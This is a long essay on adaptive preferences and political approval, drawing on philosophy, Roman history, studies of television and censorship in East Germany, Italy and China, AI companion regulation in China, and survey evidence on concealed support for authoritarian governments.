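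Under Khader's procedure, he therefore consults the woman. He needs her to explain the trade-off, help specify what flourishing would mean in her life, and decide whether his arguments persuade her. If he overruled her and confronted the husband, she might lose the income and safety she was trying to protect.

The version of the definition that Robeyns quotes in the LibreTexts chapter has a different third condition, which is that we must think the person would not have formed the preference in conditions that favoured flourishing. The woman who visited the school might well have wanted schooling if she had grown up with it, so her preference could still be adaptive by this version. By the first version, it stops being adaptive once we have no reason to think that more reflection or better conditions would change her mind. The first version is more useful in practice because it lets her show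 that the people who suspected her were wrong.

Ann Cudd, who reviewed the book, thinks the HIV case is an odd example. As she sees it, the woman has simply chosen to risk dying later of HIV rather than sooner from starvation or assault. She also asks why Khader would call a preference adaptive if only the circumstances need to change. Her objection resembles Baber's view that people in such cases have ordinary preferences and bad options.

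### Women who bargain with custom

*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* goes further, arguing that forced trade-offs shouldn't count as adaptive preferences. In its example, a mother who can't feed her daughter realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a financially stable man. An outsider who concluded that the mother had learned to value such marriages would have missed that she had no food.

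The philosopher Uma Narayan objects more generally to writers who treat women in other cultures as the dupes of patriarchal customs. She thinks many of these women are bargaining with custom. A woman might find her veil hot and inconvenient, value the modesty it expresses, and know that her father will let her take a job only if she wears it. She might wear it, take the job and hope for better terms later. Someone who asked only whether she "preferred the veil" would learn almost nothing about what she wanted. Terlazzo cites Narayan's 2002 essay as a major criticism of the idea of adaptive preferences, since that idea seems to deny that such women know what is good for them.

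Khader can accept most of this. She thinks people with adaptive preferences fail to want what is good for them only in some areas of their lives, and that outsiders should look for signs of resistance and build on them. Jayamma, who fiercely defended her bodily integrity but didn't protest about her wages, fits this description well. A woman may also bargain cleverly and still get unfair terms. If her father lets her take a job only because she wears a veil she dislikes, her choice is evidence of her good sense, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to set the condition.

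### Can a test avoid insulting people?

Even a careful outsider may insult the people he is trying to help. Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect means letting them live by their own convictions, which a state following Nussbaum's approach can do. Secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo thinks a state fails to show this second kind if it officially declares that a citizen's considered convictions are incompatible with a fully human life.

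Terlazzo compares two American documents. The Constitution gives each state two senators, and someone who dislikes the rule can live under it without the government calling her values false. The Declaration of Independence says it is self-evident that all men are created equal, so anyone who disagrees is officially mistaken about what matters. The comparison also suggests a limit to her argument, since most people would think a state is right to say its citizens are equals. She allows that other duties may sometimes outweigh this kind of respect, and mentions the postwar German state's duty to protect people neo-Nazis target.

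Her best argument compares two women who both believe that women should not go to school. One went to a good school, and the other never had the chance. If a preference is adaptive when it has the wrong content *and* began in unjust deprivation, only the second woman's is adaptive. Even if she then spent ten years reading, travelling and arguing, her preference would still count as adaptive unless she changed her mind. The first woman would count as an authority on her own good all along.

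Terlazzo proposes instead that a preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to want to have it after careful reflection in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's would still help identify obstacles such as hunger, illiteracy or fear, which may prevent people from working out what they want. But a state would not use it to declare anyone's values false. If the second woman kept her view in many different settings, Terlazzo would accept it as her own.

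This resembles Christman's test, with more attention to the circumstances in which someone reflects. It still requires some judgment of value, because someone has to decide which circumstances are better. If better circumstances are just those in which people come to want schooling, the test would be insulting to the second woman, as Nussbaum's might be. If they are whatever she already considers better, her standards may have adapted too. Terlazzo's answer, roughly, is that better circumstances are those that help people find out what they want. That seems a reasonable compromise, although people will disagree about what helps.

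Terlazzo's proposal addresses whether a preference is the person's own, but not whether anyone should try to change it. Nussbaum concedes that her list goes against many preferences that women seem to have about their own lives, and that her emphasis on opportunity avoids the charge of paternalism only "to some extent". Khader responds to that charge by arguing that outsiders should decide the aims and methods of any intervention together with the people concerned. Cudd thinks this works as long as those people want to flourish, but Khader admits that some don't.

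An intervention might also come too late to help. In a talk abstract that Virginia Tech published as *Rosa Terlazzo Speaks on Adaptive Preference Interventions* (2019), Terlazzo observes that on standard accounts adaptive preferences are always bad for people, so changing them always makes people better off. She then raises the possibility that they are bad only at first. Ruth may have been worse off when she first let her friends go, but her evenings now depend on the companion, and taking it away could leave her without either the companion or her friends.

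### Disability and mistaken observers

Content tests can also be wrong about a whole group. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that the capability approach treats physical disability as the lack of a basic good, such as bodily integrity or health. If so, the approach implies that a disabled woman who prefers her life as it is prefers something worse, and Nussbaum would have to attribute her satisfaction to adaptation.

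Many people have made that assumption about disabled people who say their lives are going well. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), studies find that disabled people rate their well-being only somewhat below the population average, and not nearly as low as many non-disabled people expect. Many lead rich and rewarding lives, and for many of those who don't, discrimination and poverty are the main causes. The assumption that disability makes people badly off has contributed to doctors denying life-saving treatment to disabled infants, and to health systems giving less weight to disabled people's lives.

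Suppose that disabled people rate their lives at 6.8 out of 10 on average, while non-disabled people rate their own at 7.2 and guess that disabled people's lives are worth a 4. Disabled people may have lowered their standards, or non-disabled people may have guessed badly. People who lost their sight at thirty have at least lived both with and without it, unlike most of those guessing. Those who lost their sight may have got used to being blind, as Elster's farm worker got used to the city, but sighted people have also got used to seeing, so it would be unfair to discount only one group's opinion for that reason.

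The ratings still don't show that disability doesn't make people's lives worse. Someone who gives her life a 7 may be right that it is good, but she might have had an 8 without the disability, or without the discrimination. A small number of people could also be suffering terribly without it showing in the average. But the studies do give us reason not to dismiss disabled people's reports. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the two most common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives.

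Begon defends capability theorists by separating two reasons for discounting a preference. It may be a poor guide to what is good for the person or to what society owes her. She applies this distinction to the widows Sen discusses, only 2.5 per cent of whom called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. A widow who gave her food to her children may have understood her own interests well, and done it because she cared more about her children than about herself or expected them to look after her later. Her satisfaction with her health would still not justify sending doctors to the widowers first.

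This is a good answer to the charge of insult. A man who uses a wheelchair can be right that his life is going well, but a city still can't cite his contentment as a reason not to build ramps. Ruth, too, may judge well whether she enjoys her evenings but still be a poor guide to what her government owes her.

### Does adaptation explain what is wrong?

Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers have been too interested in adaptation. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, he takes no position on whether the preferences in the usual examples are troubling, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

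One way to test Dorsey's claim is to look for cases where the trouble occurs without adaptation. The woman who went to a good school and decided that women shouldn't attend one wasn't adapting to a lack of schooling. If her view is a bad reason to keep girls out of school, it is bad for the same reasons as the view of a woman who never had the chance to go. Adaptation can also occur without trouble. The injured athlete came to prefer coaching because she could no longer compete, and there is nothing wrong with her preference. The standard examples seem to fit Dorsey's claim as well. The women in Andhra Pradesh were malnourished without knowing it, and Jayamma's employer underpaid her. The malnutrition and the underpayment would be bad even if nobody's wants had adjusted to them.

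The hardest case for Dorsey is a government that closes a girls' school, waits until the girls lose interest, and then says there is no demand for one. If the girls had attended the school and disliked it, their lack of interest might be a fair reason not to reopen it. It isn't a fair reason if they lost interest only because the school closed, so adaptation seems to explain the whole difference between the two cases.

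Dorsey could reply that the government's real fault is using the effect of its own decision to excuse that decision. It would be equally at fault if it had used a propaganda film to talk the girls out of wanting school, which is manipulation rather than adaptation in Elster's sense. This reply seems right, and it explains more cases than adaptation does, but adaptation is still a useful warning. When people want only what they can get, it makes sense to check whether they believe something false, whether somebody has treated them unjustly, and whether somebody is using their contentment as an excuse. If none of these is true, we should stop worrying that they adapted.

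### What a combined test would ask

A combined test would use adaptation as a reason to look more closely, and then ask five questions:

1. What exactly does the person prefer, and to what alternative?
2. Does the preference put a basic interest such as health, safety or close relationships at risk?
3. What did she know, and what could she choose, when she came to prefer this?
4. Would she keep the preference after reflecting on it and trying real alternatives?
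5. What is someone using her preference to justify?

Ruth may prefer an evening with her friends to an evening with the companion, and still choose the companion because arranging to see them is trouble. Her friendships matter enough to make the other questions worth asking. She was always free to call her friends, but she may not have known how the companion would change her. If she spent several months seeing them regularly and then chose the companion again, that would be a good reason to accept the preference as hers. Her preference would then justify letting her keep the companion, but not closing the café where other people in the town meet.

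Whoever applies the test has to decide how much company a person needs for basic flourishing and whether Ruth should try the alternative for a month or a year. They also have to decide when to stop asking, because an outsider who treats every refusal as a reason for another trial will never accept her answer. Khader would want Ruth to take part in these decisions, though Ruth would bring her adapted standards to them. If the provider decided instead, it would have an interest in keeping the trial short.

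## Do provision and entertainment pacify subjects?

Ruth's provider gains from keeping her content, and people suspected rulers of the same motive long before anyone wrote about adaptive preferences. In *Satire X*, written early in the second century AD, the Roman poet Juvenal complained that the people had once handed out high offices and military commands but now cared only about bread and circuses. Circuses were chariot races, though the phrase now covers public entertainment in general.

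Juvenal used the phrase "bread and circuses" to accuse the public, though people now mostly quote it against rulers who buy off the public. Fandom's *Bread and circuses*, for instance, treats cheap food and entertainment as a politician's way to power. In A. S. Kline's version at Poetry in Translation, the Romans shed their sense of responsibility "when they lost their votes", and the mob then "curtails its desires". The emperor Tiberius had moved elections from the popular assemblies to the Senate in AD 14, roughly a century before Juvenal wrote. So in the poem people lose their power first and their interest in it afterwards, much like Elster's fox. Juvenal doesn't say that the food and the races caused this change, only that people still wanted them after giving up on the rest.

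The lines around the phrase describe the fall of Sejanus, the commander of the imperial guard, whom the emperor Tiberius had executed in AD 31. A man in the crowd says that he never liked Sejanus. Another asks what the evidence was, hears that a long letter has come from Tiberius on Capri, and is satisfied. Juvenal adds that the same crowd would have hailed Sejanus as emperor if his luck had held. If Juvenal was right, the crowd's approval showed only who had won.

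### Who got the bread and who paid for the circuses

Gaius Gracchus started the grain dole in 123 BC as a subsidised sale, and Clodius made the grain free in 58 BC. According to the biographer Suetonius, 320,000 people were receiving it when Julius Caesar cut the number to 150,000. Augustus recorded a little over 200,000 recipients in 2 BC. Recipients were adult male citizens living in Rome, whether or not they were poor. Each got about 33 kilograms of wheat a month, which was more than one man needed but too little for a family. Rome had perhaps a million people, so most got nothing directly. If the aim was to quiet the poorest, the dole was badly targeted, though it reached many of the men who might have rioted.

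Providing free grain and games was also expensive. Cicero, who hated Clodius, claimed that the grain cost nearly a fifth of the state's revenue. Under the emperors, much of it came from taxpayers in Egypt and North Africa, who didn't get to watch the races in Rome. Magistrates paid for many of the games partly with their own money, and the emperors paid for the grandest. Augustus boasted that about 10,000 men had fought in his gladiatorial shows.

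In 1976 Veyne, the historian on whom Elster relied, published a book about these gifts, also called *Bread and Circuses*. He rejects the idea that emperors gave them to take people's minds off politics. He thinks most people in most societies leave government to others without needing to be distracted. Rich men in provincial towns also paid for games, although they had no empire to protect. They did it for honour, and because their fellow citizens expected it. An emperor who gave games was showing that he was a good ruler who cared about his people's pleasures.

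This is a good argument about motives. It doesn't settle whether the Romans would have made more trouble without the grain and the races, since a gift can keep people quiet even if the giver only wanted to be admired.

The better evidence against the idea that entertainment pacified the populace is that crowds used the shows to protest and make demands of emperors. Pliny the Elder reports that when Tiberius took a favourite statue from some public baths for his bedroom, people shouted in the theatre until he put it back. According to Josephus, a crowd at the races begged Caligula to cut taxes, and he sent soldiers to kill the people who were shouting. Cassius Dio writes that in AD 190, during a grain shortage, a protest that began at the races frightened Commodus into killing his powerful chamberlain Cleander.

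The Roman circus is a poor guide to how a feed would affect Ruth's politics. Romans could no longer vote, but at the circus tens of thousands of them sat in front of their ruler and could shout together. Ruth may be far better entertained, but she watches her feed alone.

### Tocqueville, Huxley and three mechanisms

The modern version of the worry is about comfort. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a mild despotism whose government provides for people's pleasures, manages their affairs and keeps them in permanent childhood. It is happy for citizens to enjoy themselves as long as they think about nothing else. They still hold elections, and they console themselves for having guardians by thinking that they chose them.

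In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the rulers condition people from before birth to like their place in society, and supply them with casual sex, sensory films and a drug called soma. In 1958 Huxley wrote that even ancient Rome had nothing like the non-stop distraction of radio, television and cinema. The critic Neil Postman later wrote that George Orwell feared governments would ban books, while Huxley feared they wouldn't need to, because nobody would want to read one. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) opens with this passage from Postman.

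Entertainment could keep people quiet in at least three ways, which these writers tend not to distinguish. It may just take up their time. If Ruth spends four hours on her feed, she can't spend them at a council meeting, even if she dislikes the government as much as ever. It may also make people grateful to whoever provides it. Or it may make them lose interest in what another government would be like.

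These affect Ruth's approval differently. Lost time explains why she doesn't protest, but gives her no reason to tell a pollster that she approves. Gratitude does give her a reason, and it is a judgment about something real, like the gratitude of the man whose daughter the hospital saved. If she has lost interest in alternatives, she may approve without comparing the government with anything, and then her approval is weak evidence that it governs well.

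Taking away the feed for a month could show which explanation is right. If the feed had only been taking up her time, she could go back to the council that week. If she had been grateful, she might turn against the provider for taking it away. If she had lost interest in politics, she would probably find something else to watch. Nobody has run that experiment on a country, but researchers have found some situations that come close.

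### West German television in East Germany

In the 1980s most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from most of the Dresden district. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference in reception to test the common belief that Western broadcasts had undermined communist rule.

Their data come from a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, in eight districts between November 1988 and February 1989. An East German research institute collected the answers, and the state kept them secret. Respondents filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and dropped them into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 per cent said they never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere.

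Viewers and non-viewers showed almost no difference in support for the regime, but this comparison is misleading because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller instead compared Dresden with the other districts, dividing the gap in support by the gap in the share of people who watched. If support was 0.14 points higher in the other districts than in Dresden, and 66 more people in every 100 watched, the effect on someone whose viewing depended on reception would be 0.14 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.21 points.

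This comparison works only if Dresden was otherwise like the rest of East Germany. Kern and Hainmueller found that it was similar in consumer spending, housing, pollution and much else, including how it voted in 1946. East Germans also moved so rarely that few can have left Dresden to get West German television.

Watching West German television raised support for the East German regime by about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, with controls for age, sex and parents' occupations. Kern and Hainmueller put this increase at 11 to 15 per cent. A rise of 0.2 points is equivalent to one viewer in five moving up one step, for example from "largely disagree" to "largely agree" that power in East Germany was exercised in ways consistent with their views.

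Gratitude to the provider is an unlikely explanation, since the provider was the rival state. Kern and Hainmueller think viewers escaped a dull life for a few hours each night, which made the regime easier to tolerate. Viewers were 0.4 points happier with their options for recreation, on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, as they would if its crime and unemployment had put them off, but this result was not statistically significant. So the study mainly supports a mechanism missing from the list of three, in which people felt better about their lives and some of that contentment became approval of whoever governed them.

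People in Dresden may instead have supported the regime less because they felt left out, knowing that almost everyone else in the country could watch these programmes. In that case, the difference in support came more from resentment in Dresden than from television pacifying viewers elsewhere. A survey that compares places with and without a signal can't separate these explanations. In a country where nobody had Western television, nobody would have had this grievance.

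People's behavior fits either explanation. In 1988, residents of the Dresden district filed 16.4 applications per thousand people to leave the country, more than twice the average of the districts in the survey. Within the district, counties with no signal had about 6.0 applications per thousand people a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with at least some signal had 2.8. Applicants could lose their jobs, so these figures are harder to dismiss than questionnaire answers.

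The regime's behaviour bears on Elster's argument with Lukes. In the early 1960s, party youth squads tore down aerials that pointed west. By the late 1980s, local officials in the town of Weissenberg were pleading with the state to let residents keep an illegal satellite dish, saying that people there had become "much more content" and had withdrawn every application to leave. The officials had a motive to exaggerate, but the country's leaders legalised almost all private dishes in August 1988. The leaders had noticed, or at least heard, that foreign game shows made people content, and they stopped interfering, though they hadn't set out to produce this effect. That is roughly the process Elster thought implausible, in which an arrangement survives partly because it keeps subjects quiet.

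The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, within a year of the survey. A fifth of a point of extra support evidently did little to protect the regime once people thought it could fall. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that West German television had played an important part in mobilising the protests.

### Entertainment television in Italy

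Silvio Berlusconi built up his television network, later called Mediaset, more than ten years before he entered politics. In its early years it showed almost nothing but light entertainment and films, and it had no news programmes until 1991. Mountains blocked the signal in some towns but not in neighbouring ones. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared how towns with and without the signal later voted.

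The researchers calculated the strength of the channels' 1985 signal in each of about 8,100 municipalities, and the strength it would have had if Italy were flat. They held the second figure constant to isolate differences due to terrain. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, won 0.85 percentage points more of the vote when it first stood in 1994. The effect lasted for five elections, even though every town had the channels by about 1990 and early viewers had received them for only a few extra years.

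Two age groups account for the result. People who were under ten in 1985 became about 8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia, and those who were 55 or older about 10 points more likely. Durante and colleagues found no significant effect on people between those ages.

The older group had got into the habit of watching the channels. When Mediaset introduced news programmes, which favoured Berlusconi, these viewers were 17 points more likely to get their news there. The entertainment may have affected their politics only by gathering an audience for the later propaganda. A feed could affect Ruth in the same way if the provider first made it enjoyable and then began to choose her news.

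The children changed more deeply. As adults, they were about 15 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and about 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a voluntary association. They also scored about 17 points lower on a numeracy test with an average score of 253. Durante and colleagues suggest that this left them more open to simple political messages, and they show that Berlusconi used plainer language than his rivals. In 2013 the effect on Forza Italia's vote disappeared, and towns with early access voted more for the Five Star Movement, a new populist party that was very critical of Berlusconi.

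That makes gratitude an unlikely explanation here too. Durante and colleagues also tested it directly, using a 1993 poll that asked who had done most for Italy. People in places with a good early signal were no more likely to name Berlusconi, and for the most part they did not later think him more honest or sincere. The results for the youngest viewers fit a loss of interest in politics much better, and the fall in membership of associations suggests that television may also have taken up time they would have spent with other people.

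But these viewers weren't pacified in Juvenal's sense. Turnout was no lower in towns with early access, and many voters there chose a newcomer over the established parties. Entertainment made them less interested in politics but no more loyal to whoever was in power, so a government that uses it to win support could still lose votes to a more entertaining rival.

### Free access to uncensored news in Beijing

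In the German and Italian studies, researchers had to infer people's interest in alternatives from surveys and votes. Chen and Yang offered people an alternative and recorded whether they took it. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and randomly selected some of those who weren't already evading internet censorship to receive free software for doing so. The software let them read blocked sites such as the *New York Times* for eighteen months. It also logged which foreign sites they visited, which the students knew.

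Only 55 per cent of the students given just the software activated it. Other participants won a free premium account with Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 per cent of them activated it within a week. Students who used the software spent most of their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none on foreign news. This looks much like Huxley's world, where a government doesn't need to ban newspapers because nobody wants to read them.

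Fear doesn't explain this well, because most participants who used the software visited pornographic sites at least once, although they knew about the logging. Devotion to the government doesn't explain it well either. About 69 per cent said that they did not completely trust the government, and the figure was almost the same in a list experiment, a survey method that estimates how common a sensitive opinion is without any respondent revealing theirs. So even students who doubted the government didn't look for news that might have confirmed their doubts.

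Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to visit foreign news sites. Two months of newsletters about the sites made little difference. Over the next two months, Chen and Yang set four short quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. The students began to read it and continued after the payments stopped. They spent only a few minutes a week on the site, but their reading more than doubled in the week of the Panama Papers, the leak about offshore wealth that Chinese media could not cover freely. Reading done purely out of habit would probably not follow the news so closely. When the free access ran out, about 23 per cent of them paid to renew it.

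Reading uncensored news made the students more sceptical of the government, less satisfied with its performance and more likely to plan to study abroad, though no more likely to protest. On all the study's measures combined, the median student in this group moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

Of the three mechanisms, these results best support a lack of interest in alternatives, but they don't show that entertainment caused it, because the experiment didn't vary how much entertainment the students had. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated what the news was worth. If so, the students resemble the women in Andhra Pradesh more than the fox, because their indifference came more from never having had reason to want the news than from giving up on it. Their indifference also fails a test from the debate about autonomy, because it didn't last once they tried the alternative.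 One could object that paying people to read a newspaper also influences them, but the students could have stopped reading once the payments ended.

Before the experiment, they therefore approved of the government partly because of what they hadn't read, even though by then they were free to read it. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We have to carefully think about the demand for information too." His model with Chen suggests that the censorship could survive if the government gave far more students access, but might not if somebody also gave them all a reason to look.

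Taking away an entertainment can give people a reason to look for censored information, which is a risk for a government that relies on their lack of curiosity. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts on China's sudden block of Instagram in 2014. Many users found ways round the block to get their photographs back, and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

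### AI companions and the Chinese state

In none of these cases did the ruling power supply the entertainment and then collect the approval. East Germany's came from its rival, and Berlusconi was a businessman when his channels spread. Ruth's provider belongs to the government and pays her income as well, so she has far more reason to be grateful to those in power than a viewer in Leipzig had. The studies can't tell us how strong that effect would be. (Whether income and growth are good reasons to support a government is a further question.)

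No one seems to have studied AI companions the way Kern and Hainmueller studied television. China would be an obvious place to try, since it has an authoritarian government and a large companion industry. Its leaders have restricted companions, with rules on human-like AI services that have been in force since July 2026. If they thought companions kept people quiet, one might expect them to hand companions out instead.

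The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 suggests what concerned the government. It required providers to tell users clearly that they were talking to a machine and to remind them to take a break after two hours. Providers also had to watch for signs of emotional dependence and intervene if they found any. The draft also banned content that endangered national security.

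The rules are some evidence against the simplest version of Huxley's fear, because a government that only wanted its citizens to be quiet would have no reason to ask for the breaks. Officials may be worried about how companions affect their users, as regulators in democracies are, or they may want young people to marry and have children.

But the rules don't show that companions fail to pacify people. The East German authorities also began by tearing down aerials, and changed their minds when they saw what the programmes did. Companions are also harder to censor than television. An official can watch a programme before it goes out, but a companion says something different to each user in private, and some of it may be about politics. A government could reasonably want to control companions before encouraging their use. The Chinese draft encouraged human-like AI for spreading culture and for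 keeping old people company, which suggests that the regulators objected more to the lack of supervision than to artificial company itself.

Researchers might also be able to use the restrictions as a test, by following people who relied heavily on a companion before July 2026 and comparing those who lost it, or lost the features they liked, with those who didn't. If companions had mainly been taking up time, the people who lost them should pay more attention to public affairs. If companions had been making life bearable, as television seems to have done in East Germany, those people should become less satisfied with their lives, and perhaps with the government. If users had lost interest in alternatives, most would move to another app. The study would need honest answers about the government, which are harder to get in China than records of which apps people use.

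## Is approval won by delivering prosperity a judgment or an adaptation?

Ruth's monthly income is a more respectable reason to support her government than an entertaining feed. Political scientists call it performance legitimacy when people accept a government because it delivers growth, services or order. "Legitimacy" here has Weber's factual sense, so it doesn't imply that the government has a right to rule.

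In *The Third Wave* (1991), Samuel Huntington discussed the idea and thought it a risky foundation for a dictatorship. Voters in a democracy who dislike the results can replace the government and keep the system. If a dictator's only claim to rule is his results, bad results threaten the whole system, and good ones may make people feel they no longer need him. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao traces the idea far back in Chinese history, to emperors who claimed a Mandate of Heaven that they could lose by governing badly.

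### The authoritarian bargain

In an authoritarian bargain, people give up political influence in return for material benefits, usually without an explicit agreement. In *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, Desai, Olofsgård and Yousef (2009) mention Mexico, where the ruling party looked after organised labour for many years and the unions supported its restrictions on political freedom. A person can keep to such a bargain without thinking the government legitimate, because she may have more to lose by breaking it.

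Desai and colleagues model the bargain as a game between a ruler and a typical citizen. The ruler controls a sum of money and also sets policy. He would like to keep all the money and choose the policy that suits him. The citizen can accept what he offers or join an uprising. If the uprising succeeds, the citizens take the money and choose the policy. If it fails, they get no money and the ruler's favourite policy. To prevent an uprising, his offer must be worth at least as much to her as the gamble:

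value of the offer ≥ p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of losing)

Here p is the chance that an uprising succeeds. Suppose there are 10 units of money per citizen, and a citizen values getting the policy she wants at another 4 units and losing at nothing. If p is one half, an uprising is worth 7 units to her. The ruler can match that with 7 units of money and no influence, 5 units and a policy halfway to the one she wants, or 3 units and exactly the policy she wants.

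Now suppose the oil price falls, leaving only 6 units per citizen. There is less to win, so the gamble is worth only 5. But if the ruler paid all of that in money, he would keep 1 unit instead of 3, and each unit matters more to him when he has few. So he has a reason to pay less in money and concede some influence instead. The smaller prize also lets him offer less overall, so people end up with more influence than before only if his stronger reason to keep money outweighs this reduction.

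When Desai and colleagues tested the model on up to 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999, the pressure to swap money for influence seemed to be the larger effect. Governments that collected more revenue without taxing anyone, such as from the profits of state companies, spent more on welfare and allowed fewer political rights. The estimates imply that doubling this revenue goes with about 15 per cent more welfare spending, but a fall of only about a hundredth of the full range on an index of democracy. So money seems to buy some acquiescence, but it explains little about why some dictatorships are more closed than others. The bargain also tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

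The citizen in this model accepts the ruler's offer because she expects less from an uprising, not because she approves of him. If the army became stronger and p fell to one tenth, an uprising would be worth 1.4 units to her, and the ruler could cut her benefits by 80 per cent without provoking her. Anyone who mistook her quiet for approval would think he was as popular as before the cut.

### What Chinese people told interviewers

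To learn about approval, researchers have to ask. The Ash Center at Harvard did so in China in eight rounds between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 face-to-face interviews. A Chinese firm carried them out, because China doesn't let foreign firms conduct polls directly, and its government, according to the Harvard Gazette, scrutinises opinion polling heavily. Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020), in *Understanding CCP Resilience*, report these shares of people who were fairly or very satisfied:

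| Level of government | 2003 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Provincial | 75% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| County | 52% | 72% | 63% | 74% |
| Township | 44% | 64% | 55% | 70% |

More than half the respondents in 2003 told a stranger that they were dissatisfied with their township government, so they weren't too frightened to criticise local officials, though they may have been too frightened to criticise the leaders in Beijing. Satisfaction with township government also rose by 15 points in little more than a year at the end of the survey period. Services can't plausibly have improved that fast, so it would be unwise to rely on any single round.

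The long-run rise in satisfaction was largest among the people who had gained most from new policies. In 2005, 58 per cent of villagers had none of the six kinds of insurance or welfare the survey asked about, such as medical insurance and pensions. By 2011, 13 per cent had none. Between 2003 and 2016, satisfaction with township governments rose by 0.76 points on a four-point scale among poorer rural people and by 0.42 points among richer ones. These differences largely disappeared once Cunningham and colleagues accounted for local welfare spending, roads and the gap between urban and rural incomes. One would expect this if people noticed what their local governments did for them.

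People's ratings of the government also fell at times. The share who thought local officials were clean fell from 43 per cent in 2009 to 35 per cent in 2011, after several corruption scandals and a train disaster at Wenzhou that many people blamed on the railway authorities. It reached 65 per cent in 2016, after Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. Publicity for the campaign may explain some of this rise, since most people can't observe how much corruption there is. Views about fairness improved less steadily. In 2003, half of respondents thought local officials were beholden to the wealthy, compared with 51 per cent in 2015 and 40 per cent in 2016.

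Cunningham and colleagues warn that people used to rising living standards will expect them to keep rising. Adaptation can therefore hurt a ruler too. A family that sees 8 per cent growth as normal may feel let down by 3 per cent, even though it is still getting richer.

### How much approval is concealment?

Ruth isn't afraid of the pollster, but some Chinese respondents may be. List experiments like Chen and Yang's can estimate how many are hiding their views. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask each person how many items on a list she supports, without asking which. One group's list has an extra, sensitive item. In January 2015, Russians who saw a list of three politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and those whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference, 0.81, implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent when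 interviewers asked directly.

In China, the gap between direct answers and list estimates is usually larger. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people online in 2018, soon after China removed presidential term limits. About 90 per cent said directly that they trusted the central government, but the list estimate was 77 per cent. For local government, the figures were 72 and 67 per cent. Of those who gave an opinion on removing term limits, 60 per cent said directly that they supported it, but the list estimate was about 37 per cent.

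Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in China and found gaps of 16 to 22 points between direct answers and list estimates. The gaps were largest among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. A later study by Carter, Carter and Schick found still less support. Hickel reports in *Support for government in China* that its list estimates put support for Xi at 65 to 70 per cent, compared with about 94 per cent when respondents were asked directly in June 2020. The lists also suggested that nearly 40 per cent of people avoided protest for fear of repression, though hardly anyone said so openly.

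Fear may not explain all of these gaps. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to make a good impression exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did. Some respondents may have thought it rude to say they distrusted the country's leaders, much as Sen's widows may have thought it improper to complain about their health.

Some of the gap may come from the method rather than from concealment. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, tested the method on people Russians had no reason to fear. When asked directly in March 2021, 56 per cent of Russians said they supported Fidel Castro, who had been dead for more than four years, but the list estimate was 34 per cent. For Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, the figures were 61 and 39 per cent. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer,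 which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. Putin's gap in June 2021 was 21 to 23 points, about the same as Brezhnev's, so we can learn very little about fear from it.

If Chinese respondents undercount as much as Russians did, most of the gap in the Chinese studies could disappear. One of Nicholson and Huang's results suggests that some of it would remain. They added either the central or the local government to the same basic list, so both lists were equally long, but the gap was 14 points for the central government and only 5 for the local one. But with samples of this size, that difference might be chance. The studies could also understate the gap, since someone who thinks the state is monitoring her computer may not trust a list experiment either.

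Skipped survey questions are another clue to whether people are hiding their opinions. *In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people decline to answer questions about their government and harmless questions. It reports that people in many autocracies skip the political questions no more than people in democracies do, though self-censorship is higher where nobody can challenge the country's leader in an election. China is such a country. But a frightened person might think it safer to say "very satisfied" than to refuse to answer.

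Earlier list experiments reviewed by Nicholson and Huang found that people overstate their trust in China's leaders by between 4 and 28 points. Even if the largest estimate is right and all of the overstatement is concealment, most people would still trust the central government. Fear therefore explains only part of the reported approval.

### Fear, judgment and adaptation

Suppose a government's approval rating is 90 per cent. People may be afraid to say anything else. They may have looked at the government's results and fairly concluded that it is doing well. Or they may have adapted, and approve because they no longer think anything better is possible. To tell these apart, one could look at how approval changes when results get worse, and when people learn that a comparable country does better.

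| If approval comes from | Results worsen and stay bad | People learn of a better alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Open approval stays high | Open approval stays high |
| Fair judgment | Approval falls and stays down | Approval falls if the comparison is fair |
| Adaptation | Approval falls, then recovers | Approval falls if ignorance was sustaining it |

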